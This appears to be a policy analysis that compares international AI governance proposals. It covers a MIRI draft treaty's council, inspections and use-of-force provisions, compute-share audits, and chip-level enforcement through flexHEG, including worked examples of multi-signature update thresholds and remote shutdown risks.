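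Most of the safeguards apply once the action has begun. As soon as security permits, the country must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions for stopping. It may not annex territory, and other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews every action, but it needs consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues reply that countries already use force this way, citing the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that stating the threat openly strengthens deterrence and makes it possible to set limits. The point about limits is persuasive, because a country that has promised to name its targets and its conditions for stopping will find it harder to widen a war.

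But a government can be sure of its evidence and still be wrong. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed, while UN inspectors were asking for more time. A treaty that lets each country judge its own evidence would not have prevented that mistake.

The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments accept earlier action when an attack is imminent, but training an AI model is hard to describe as an attack. The Charter also overrides conflicting treaties. Members might be able to consent in advance to strikes on their own territory, but countries outside the agreement have given no such consent.

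### What the draft changes in the chemical weapons rules

Much of the procedure comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Scher and colleagues say they modelled their challenge inspections on the convention's, but they reversed the rule that makes those inspections hard to block. Under Article IX of the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. In the MIRI draft, an inspection goes ahead only if every Council member agrees, and the draft does not bar an accused member from voting.

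| | MIRI draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a complaint | 5 days | 10 days |
| Council | Two countries at first | 41 countries, elected by region |
| If the Council cannot agree on an inspection | No inspection | Inspection goes ahead |
| Access to the site | Within 24 hours of the Council's decision | Up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country |
| Who decides on penalties | The Council | All member countries together |
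| Use of force | Allowed without a ruling | Not authorised, though grave cases can go to the UN |

Both deadlines in the MIRI draft are shorter than those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which makes sense because a training run can finish in days. The draft also concentrates decisions on penalties much more than the convention, whose Article XII has the council recommend penalties and the conference of all members decide on them. Article XIV of the convention lets countries take disputes about the treaty to the International Court of Justice if both consent. The MIRI draft drops that option, so no judge outside the Council would interpret the agreement.

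The convention also discourages frivolous complaints by letting its council consider making a country that abuses the inspection procedure pay some of the cost. The MIRI draft limits inspections to 20 a year in each country, which protects the accused from harassment but could shield a country with many suspicious sites.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

The convention's inspection rules are much better designed than the draft's, but countries haven't used them. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), a report from the organisation that enforces the convention, says no member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Members have preferred ad hoc missions to countries such as Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. A country that accuses another is embarrassed if inspectors find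 nothing, and its accusation may prompt one in return. The United States and China would have the same reasons not to request inspections.

When an inspection power goes unused, members also prepare less for it. By May 2025, 51 members had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter the country, and it had no record of usable radio frequencies for 107 members. The 24-hour deadline in the MIRI draft would be of little use if inspectors had to wait for visas.

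Syria's case shows how slowly the convention's penalties can come. In April 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in March 2017. Members suspended Syria's voting rights and its right to hold office in the organisation in April 2021, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. The penalty came four years after the attacks and did Syria little harm.

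In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France acted on their own and bombed three sites they linked to Syria's weapons programme. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target. Inspectors could have checked that site before the bombing. But an inspection would not have punished Syria for the attack, and slow penalties give countries a reason to act alone.

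The OPCW has also had trouble protecting its independence. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani, before his term ended. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back. The MIRI draft lets the Council recall the head of the CTB without giving a reason, but both countries would have to agree, which gives the head some protection from either one acting alone.

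### A dispute over a hidden cluster

Suppose country A learns that country B has 3,000 H100s running in a warehouse it never declared. Neither sits on the Council. A complains at noon on 1 March.

| Point in the dispute | Fixed by the text | Left to the Council |
|---|---|---|
| B's explanation | Due by noon on 6 March | Whether it is good enough, if A takes the case further |
| Inspection | Every Council member must agree | Whether to approve one, and when |
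| Access | Within 24 hours of approval | Nothing |
| Violation | An undeclared cluster of this size breaks the rules | Whether to say so |
| Penalty | A list of possible measures | Which to impose, if any, and for how long |
| Appeal | None | Whether to reconsider |

The five days allowed for B's explanation are already too long. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 3,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just under four days. If B starts training when A complains, it passes the limit on the morning of 5 March, a day before its explanation is due.

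The CTB might be able to stop the cluster sooner under another article, which requires owners to switch off AI hardware if the CTB cannot be sure they are using it legally. This is a sensible emergency rule because it does not require proof of a violation. But the article mainly concerns declared sites, so B could argue that it does not apply. Any Council member could also veto the CTB's decision.

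An inspection could also fail for political reasons. If B is a close American ally, the United States can refuse to approve the inspection. If the Council approves it, B can still reject individual inspectors, because both countries must accept the team. The draft requires the CTB to maintain lists of approved inspectors, but this would prevent delay only if B had already accepted enough of those inspectors.

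Suppose inspectors get in and find the chips. B has broken the agreement even if a private company hid them without the government's knowledge, because each country must ensure that all large clusters are in declared sites. But the Council can choose almost any penalty. It could install cameras, take the 3,000 chips (worth roughly $94 million at 2025 prices), or demand that B give up all its AI hardware. A published scale of penalties, like the one in the Kyoto Protocol, would make the outcome easier to predict.

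A could also decide to bomb the warehouse. Before 5 March, A would need evidence that B was aiming for superintelligence, because the presumption covers training above the limit, not possessing undeclared chips. After that date, the presumption would help A if B was training a model. But A may be unable to tell from outside whether the chips are training a model or running a weather forecast. If A guesses wrong, the Council can penalise it, but the draft gives B no right to compensation.

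### Judges who are also parties

The United States and China would write the detailed rules, provide inspectors, judge violations and carry out most of the enforcement. They are also the two countries with the most advanced AI companies. Because both would have vetoes, the Council could never rule against either country without that country's consent.

Scher and colleagues answer that the arrangement reflects how power is already distributed, and that no agreement can work without both countries. They expect each country to rely on its own intelligence services, and the draft entitles both to everything the CTB learns. This is realistic, but it means that the two most important members would stay honest because they fear being caught and attacked, and that Article XI would mostly govern everyone else.

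With only two members on the council, barring a country from voting on its own case, as the chemical weapons rules do for inspections, would leave that country's main rival as the sole judge. A better council would have perhaps seven members and decide by a large majority, with the disputing countries excluded from the vote. The draft allows new members but keeps the consensus rule, so each new member would have a veto.

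Other members would have little protection. The Council can amend the agreement by consensus, and its amendments bind every country, but members outside the Council can only make recommendations. A country that objects can withdraw with a year's notice, but during that year it must give up or disable all its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Canada faced no such requirement when it left the Kyoto Protocol. The strict exit terms stop a country from collecting chips inside the agreement and then leaving to build superintelligence. They would be fairer if members could reject amendments that increased their obligations.

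A country might reasonably prefer never to join. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that members could pressure holdouts by denying them chips and banning imports of their AI services, while offering members access to shared computing power. This could sway a country with few chips of its own. The team cites the sanctions on North Korea as a precedent, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite them.

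### Changing the limits

The head of the CTB can immediately change the training limits, the cluster size and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be a security risk. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the whole Council approves it. This power allows a fast response to a surprise, and the expiry date protects countries from a hasty rule imposed by one official. The draft does not require the CTB to publish the change or exempt training runs already under way.

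Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. The rule also lets a single member block permanent tightening. If China wanted to lower the upper limit to 10²³ FLOP and the United States refused, the old limit would return after 30 days, however strong the evidence for the change.

The draft agreement lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought those models could do little to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That assumption is already out of date. By November 2026, AI was causing most of the speed-up that METR found in Anthropic's research, and limits on training would not stop such models from doing research. Scher and colleagues had warned that waiting would make it necessary to control how people use models as well, which would be more invasive.

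### Too much power in one place

An agreement to track chips, approve training runs and monitor researchers could help governments oppress people. Officials might question scientists about their work or keep track of where they are employed. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but think the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave one to ten people with unmatched power. They suggest narrow legal powers, shared international control and transparency as safeguards.

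The two vetoes make it hard for the Council to abuse its power against a country that either veto holder wants to protect. But they don't protect individual researchers, because each government would enforce the research ban at home. The draft offers special protection only to people who report violations. It could also require every member to let researchers challenge penalties before an independent court.

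### A pause that starts with a safety finding

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. A network of government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and test models above it at intervals during development. If the institutes decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member countries would have to pause its development.

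This proposal separates fact-finding from politics much better than the MIRI draft does. A country would have a duty to act on the finding without a council vote. The proposal is also less restrictive, because a large model could go ahead if it passed the tests. But it would depend heavily on those tests, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that current evaluations cannot certify a model as safe.

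The proposal's summary does not define "unacceptable risk". It requires the institutes to be convinced that a model is safe enough, but orders a pause only if they determine that it is too dangerous. An institute that was unsure would not know which rule to follow. The proposal also has no procedure for developers to contest findings or for settling disagreements between institutes.

Such disagreements are likely. An institute may get full access only to models from its own country, so the others would have to trust its results. Each institute also belongs to a government that may not want to pause its country's leading developer. The countries themselves would enforce the pause, and the proposal does not specify what happens if a country refuses.

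A treaty could combine the two designs. A finding by institutes from several countries would pause a model automatically, and a council could lift the pause only by a large majority that excluded the developer's home country. A deadlock would keep the model paused, whereas in the MIRI draft it prevents the Council from acting. Pauses based on mistaken findings would last longer, so the developer would need a quick second test by people who had not taken part in the first.

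## Compute audits and rules built into chips

Under the MIRI draft, two governments would decide whether a country had broken a compute limit and what should happen next. Other proposals would leave much less to human judgment. Auditors could check whether a developer divides its compute according to fixed percentages, or chips could block work that breaks a rule.

### Fixed shares of compute

*How to pace the US frontier*, a plan published in early August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, would make US developers use most of their compute for things other than building stronger models. A developer might have to use at least 70% of its total compute to run finished models for outside customers (inference) and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including training. Auditors with access much like an employee's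 would check the figures.

A developer with 1,000,000 chip-hours a day could divide them like this:

| Use | Share of total | Chip-hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Inference for outside customers | At least 70% | 700,000 |
| Published safety research | At least 25% | 250,000 |
| Everything else | At most 5% | 50,000 |

Small mistakes in classifying the work can greatly change how much research the developer can do. If auditors count 30,000 chip-hours of its research as customer service, an error of 3 percentage points, the developer can use 80,000 chip-hours for research, 60% more than the rule allows. If they instead count 30,000 chip-hours of customer service as research, the developer has to cut its actual research to 20,000 chip-hours to comply.

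Changing one of the minimums by a percentage point shifts only 10,000 chip-hours, but changing a definition can easily shift more. Suppose the developer spends 30,000 chip-hours a day on AI that monitors customers' conversations for misuse. The developer keeps all 50,000 of its remaining hours if this counts as serving customers, but only 20,000 if it counts as neither service nor safety research. The second classification would discourage the developer from monitoring.

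The meaning of "total" matters just as much. A newer company might have the same number of chips but only enough customers to fill 400,000 chip-hours a day. If the total covers only chips in use, the company can meet the rule by running about 571,000 chip-hours a day and leaving the rest idle. If idle chips count too, it cannot reach 70% with its own customers. It could rent its spare chips to another business, but the rule would have to specify whether that counts as inference.

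The plan tries to keep customer service separate from research by having developers agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data. This boundary may still become harder to draw. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the distinction between training and inference may become unreliable for regulators, partly because models can now gain abilities from extra computation while answering.

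### Checking publication instead of purpose

Most AI research improves both safety and capabilities, so auditors would struggle to sort it by purpose. The AI Futures Project would have them check instead whether the developer published the research. A developer that used this compute to strengthen its models would pay for all of the research and share the results with its competitors.

By default, the developer would publish all the results and code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more, as long as they still published any advance in capabilities. Auditors would need to use judgment to decide whether a withheld detail could help someone build a stronger model. If they required developers to publish too much, the research would be less useful, because developers would keep their best methods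 out of it.

The plan therefore starts the safety minimum at about 5% and raises it to perhaps 25% once the research seems to improve safety without advancing capabilities too much. If the customer minimum were already 70%, the developer in the example would at first keep 250,000 chip-hours a day for other work, five times as many as under the full plan. Someone has to decide when to raise the safety minimum, and the government would also adjust both minimums as it measured how fast capabilities improved. Developers could plan for these changes only if the government published the measurements and the steps it would take beforehand.

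The group argues that a government could not use such a rule to target a company it disliked, because the same percentages apply to every company. A false count is easier to expose than a biased opinion. But the same percentages can affect companies very differently, as the company with too few customers shows, and whoever writes the definitions can favour one kind of business over another.

Another of the group's options would let developers use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors could easily check the date, but they would still have to decide what counts as AI research.

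The group's own ideal relies far more on judgment. Outside assessors would estimate the existential risk that each company creates, and the government might cap it at 1% a month, which would still allow about an 11% chance of disaster per company over a year. This system would reward a company for adopting safer methods, which a fixed percentage does not. But nobody could prove that an assessor's estimate was biased, and the group concedes that a hostile government could abuse the system more easily.

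### Chips that check the rule first

Rules built into chips could prevent violations that auditors would usually discover only after they had begun. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for this purpose, flexHEG. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor", which would have access to all the data and instructions going in and out. The design would be open source so that rival states could inspect it. The paper presents flexHEG as a substitute for the trusted third party that rival states struggle to find.

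Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe several ways to check a rule. The most predictable works roughly like this:

1. The developer gives the guarantee processor a full description of the planned computation.
2. The processor compares the description with the rules and refuses the job if it breaks one.
3. If the job goes ahead, the processor recalculates random samples of the results to confirm that the chip is doing what the developer described.
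4. It keeps a count of the operations behind each result and passes the count on whenever it sends the result to another chip.
5. It blocks any step that would take a training run over the limit.

This suits programs whose steps the developer knows in advance. In many modern models, some steps are determined only while the model runs, so the processor would have to check those steps then.

When chips share work, the same operations can be counted twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends its results to another, which performs 1,000 more and returns the results with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds its own 2,000 again, it gets 5,000. Each chip therefore keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed. For a cluster of a million chips, this list would take only about 30 megabytes.

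A developer could find such a rule easier to plan for than any human arbiter's, because it could run the published checking code on a planned job before spending money on it. The processor would also apply the limit even if customers would miss the model, so the limit would not give way as Kydland and Prescott feared.

The processor could issue certificates instead of blocking anything, for example certifying that a model took less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train without revealing the exact figure. Owners could also lock their own chips to a rule for a fixed period, during which even they could not remove it.

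Certificates alone may make a better treaty than enforcement does. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model two rival states that can keep an agreement or break it and race. Keeping it is worth 1 to each state, winning a race 1.5, and losing nothing. A race also has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If *p* is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins, breaking it pays only if

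1.5 × 0.9 × *p* > 1

which requires *p* to be above 74%. With certificates, the other state can start racing as soon as it detects the violation, which keeps *p* low. If its own chips still enforce the old rules, it may take longer to respond. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect an agreement based on certificates to be more stable. The exact figures depend heavily on their assumptions. If winning is worth 2, for example, breaking the agreement pays once *p* exceeds 56%.

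### How many parties should approve a change

A rule built into a chip becomes outdated like any other rule, so someone must be able to change it. In flexHEG, the change would come as a software update, which the chip would accept only if enough of the listed parties had digitally signed it with their secret keys. If *k* of *n* parties must sign, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block a change by refusing.

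Suppose five governments hold keys. Each has a 10% chance of backing an abusive update, perhaps because a faction has taken it over, and a 10% chance of refusing an update that everyone needs. If they decide independently, the risks are:

| Signatures required | Chance that an abusive update passes | Governments needed to block | Chance that a needed update fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.9% | Three | 0.9% |
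| Four | 0.05% | Two | 8% |
| Five | 0.001% | One | 41% |

Requiring four signatures instead of three makes capture nearly 20 times less likely and deadlock nearly 10 times more likely if governments decide independently. They rarely do, which strengthens the case for four. If three of the five are close allies that always vote together, the chance of an abusive update rises to 10% under the three-signature rule. Under the four-signature rule it is about 2%, because the allies still need an outsider to sign. In a council of two, like the one in the MIRI draft, either country could change the rules alone if one signature were enough, or block every change if both were required.

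Different changes can require different numbers of signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for rewriting the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a number within a set range. Three governments could then set a training limit anywhere between, say, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, while most other changes would require four. Changes to the voting rule should require all five, since otherwise four could vote to remove the fifth.

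A deadlock could also shut down the chips. To get everyone to install new rules, each version would expire after perhaps three months, and chips without a current version would stop working. Aarne and Petrie would require every party to sign a new rule but let a majority extend the old one. In the example, one government's refusal to sign would then leave the existing rule in force, and the chips would stop only if three governments refused an extension. But a single government could still block tighter rules, as in the MIRI draft.

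### What is ready

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-related mechanisms in April 2026 and rated how close each was to use. These are some of the ratings:

| Readiness in April 2026 | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Data-centre inspections, cloud billing records, power monitoring, cutting off cloud customers |
| Needs engineering | Chip registries, software that checks a chip's location |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counting of operations on the chip, flexHEG, off-switches in the chip |
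| Speculative | Several parties signing to authorise each training run |

Audits could start years before chips enforced anything. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and that the metering would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. If the work had started in April 2026, metering would be widespread enough between late 2031 and spring 2034. Petrie and Aarne think a version for existing equipment could arrive in 2 to 4 years if it proved easy to integrate. AI could probably speed up software development, but manufacturing new chips and replacing old ones would still take years.

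Nvidia's H100 chip already has some of the features that compute audits and built-in rules would need. It counts its operations and can prove which firmware it is running, but Nvidia designed these features for debugging and cloud security. According to Ansari, the chip's protected mode did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

Automatic classification is also not precise enough for the audit plan. In cooperative data centres, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy. If its errors fell evenly across the 1,000,000 chip-hours in the first example, it would misclassify 50,000, as many as the developer may use for its own research. Auditors would also have to make finer distinctions, such as whether a model is answering a customer or helping the developer's own staff.

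Rules built into new chips would not cover chips already in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that existing chips will run for years with few or no guarantees, and treats flexHEG as one of several layers of protection. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Inspectors and registries would still have to account for the other 4.5 million.

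Governments may also have limited time to require such features. Their power to do so depends on the concentration of chipmaking, and Ansari warns that China's investment in its own industry could end that concentration before the technology is ready.

### Surveillance and remote shutdown

A processor that monitors everything an AI chip does could help governments spy on the chip's users. Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement only in specialised AI chips, not in personal devices. Owners would always know what they were certifying and could refuse. This would protect them from secret monitoring, but a government could make refusal illegal. Early versions would also need physical inspections to catch tampering, so someone would have to keep a register of who owns the chips and where they are.

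Remote shutdown is a greater danger. A chip could require a signed operating licence that expired every few months, and whoever issued the licences could stop the chip by not renewing its licence. Commerce had to send Anthropic a letter in June 2026, but a licensing authority could shut down a company without writing to it. The rules should therefore require the authority to give notice and reasons before it lets a licence lapse.

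Petrie and colleagues suggest letting a chip accept a licence from any one of several states. With five issuers, the chip would stop only if all five refused, whereas any one of them could stop a chip that needed all five licences. Requiring more signatures protects owners from abusive updates but makes abusive shutdowns easier.

Countries that import their chips may not accept either arrangement. Ansari expects them to resist a system that gives chip-producing states, above all the United States, such power over their infrastructure. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants with their governments' consent, but it cannot switch them off from abroad. Established AI companies might also use control over compute to hold back academic or open-source competitors.

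The proposed protection against a faction that gains control of the updates is a permanent "bill of rights". It would guarantee that small clusters always work, and that approved tasks do too, such as running a model that officials had found safe. But nobody could reliably force owners to install a correction, so a mistake in these guarantees might last as long as the chips. The original flexHEG idea went further and limited what later rules could contain, for example by banning any rule that made chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably not feasible in early versions, and that those in power might not choose to accept such limits.

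### Disputes that code cannot settle

Code applies a rule the same way every time, even when the result is plainly wrong. Suppose a cluster runs 20,000 jobs a day and the guarantee processor wrongly blocks one in 10,000, or two a day. If one of those is a large training run, thousands of chips may stand idle until someone corrects the error. The developer may not want to reveal the job to prove that it was legal. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead produce a different, harmless job that sets off the same false alarm. This would be good evidence, but someone would have to examine it and decide whether the two cases are alike.

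Even a chip that works perfectly cannot distinguish some harmful jobs from legitimate ones. An AI model that searches a program for security flaws may perform the same computation whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. A human adjudicator can ask who ordered the search and whether the program's owner agreed to it, but the chip cannot get this information.

Other jobs deserve an exception. A weather service might need to exceed the limit to train a forecasting model during hurricane season, even though the people who set the limit were thinking of chatbots. They could exempt weather models in the next update, but someone would then have to decide which models qualify.

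Audits leave more time for such disputes, because the developer can keep working while it argues. The AI Futures Project would have the auditors themselves hear requests to withhold research, and it sets out no separate appeal over how they classify compute. An independent adjudicator should hear disputes over classification, because an error of 3 percentage points can more than halve a developer's research. The adjudicator could also rule in advance on questions such as whether monitoring counts as customer service, and publish the answers for other developers to use.

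A court might struggle to correct an abusive update. The chip can verify that four of the five governments signed, but not whether they had lawful reasons. A judge in one of those four countries might order its government not to sign the next version, but the other three could replace its signature with the fifth government's.

Even a developer that wins its case may have to wait, because the adjudicator's ruling does not by itself restart the developer's chips. If every exception needs signatures from four governments, two of them can block the ruling by not signing. The adjudicator should therefore have its own key, valid for one described job and a limited time. The adjudicator should publish each use of the key, and the chips should reject exceptions above a set size unless four governments also sign.
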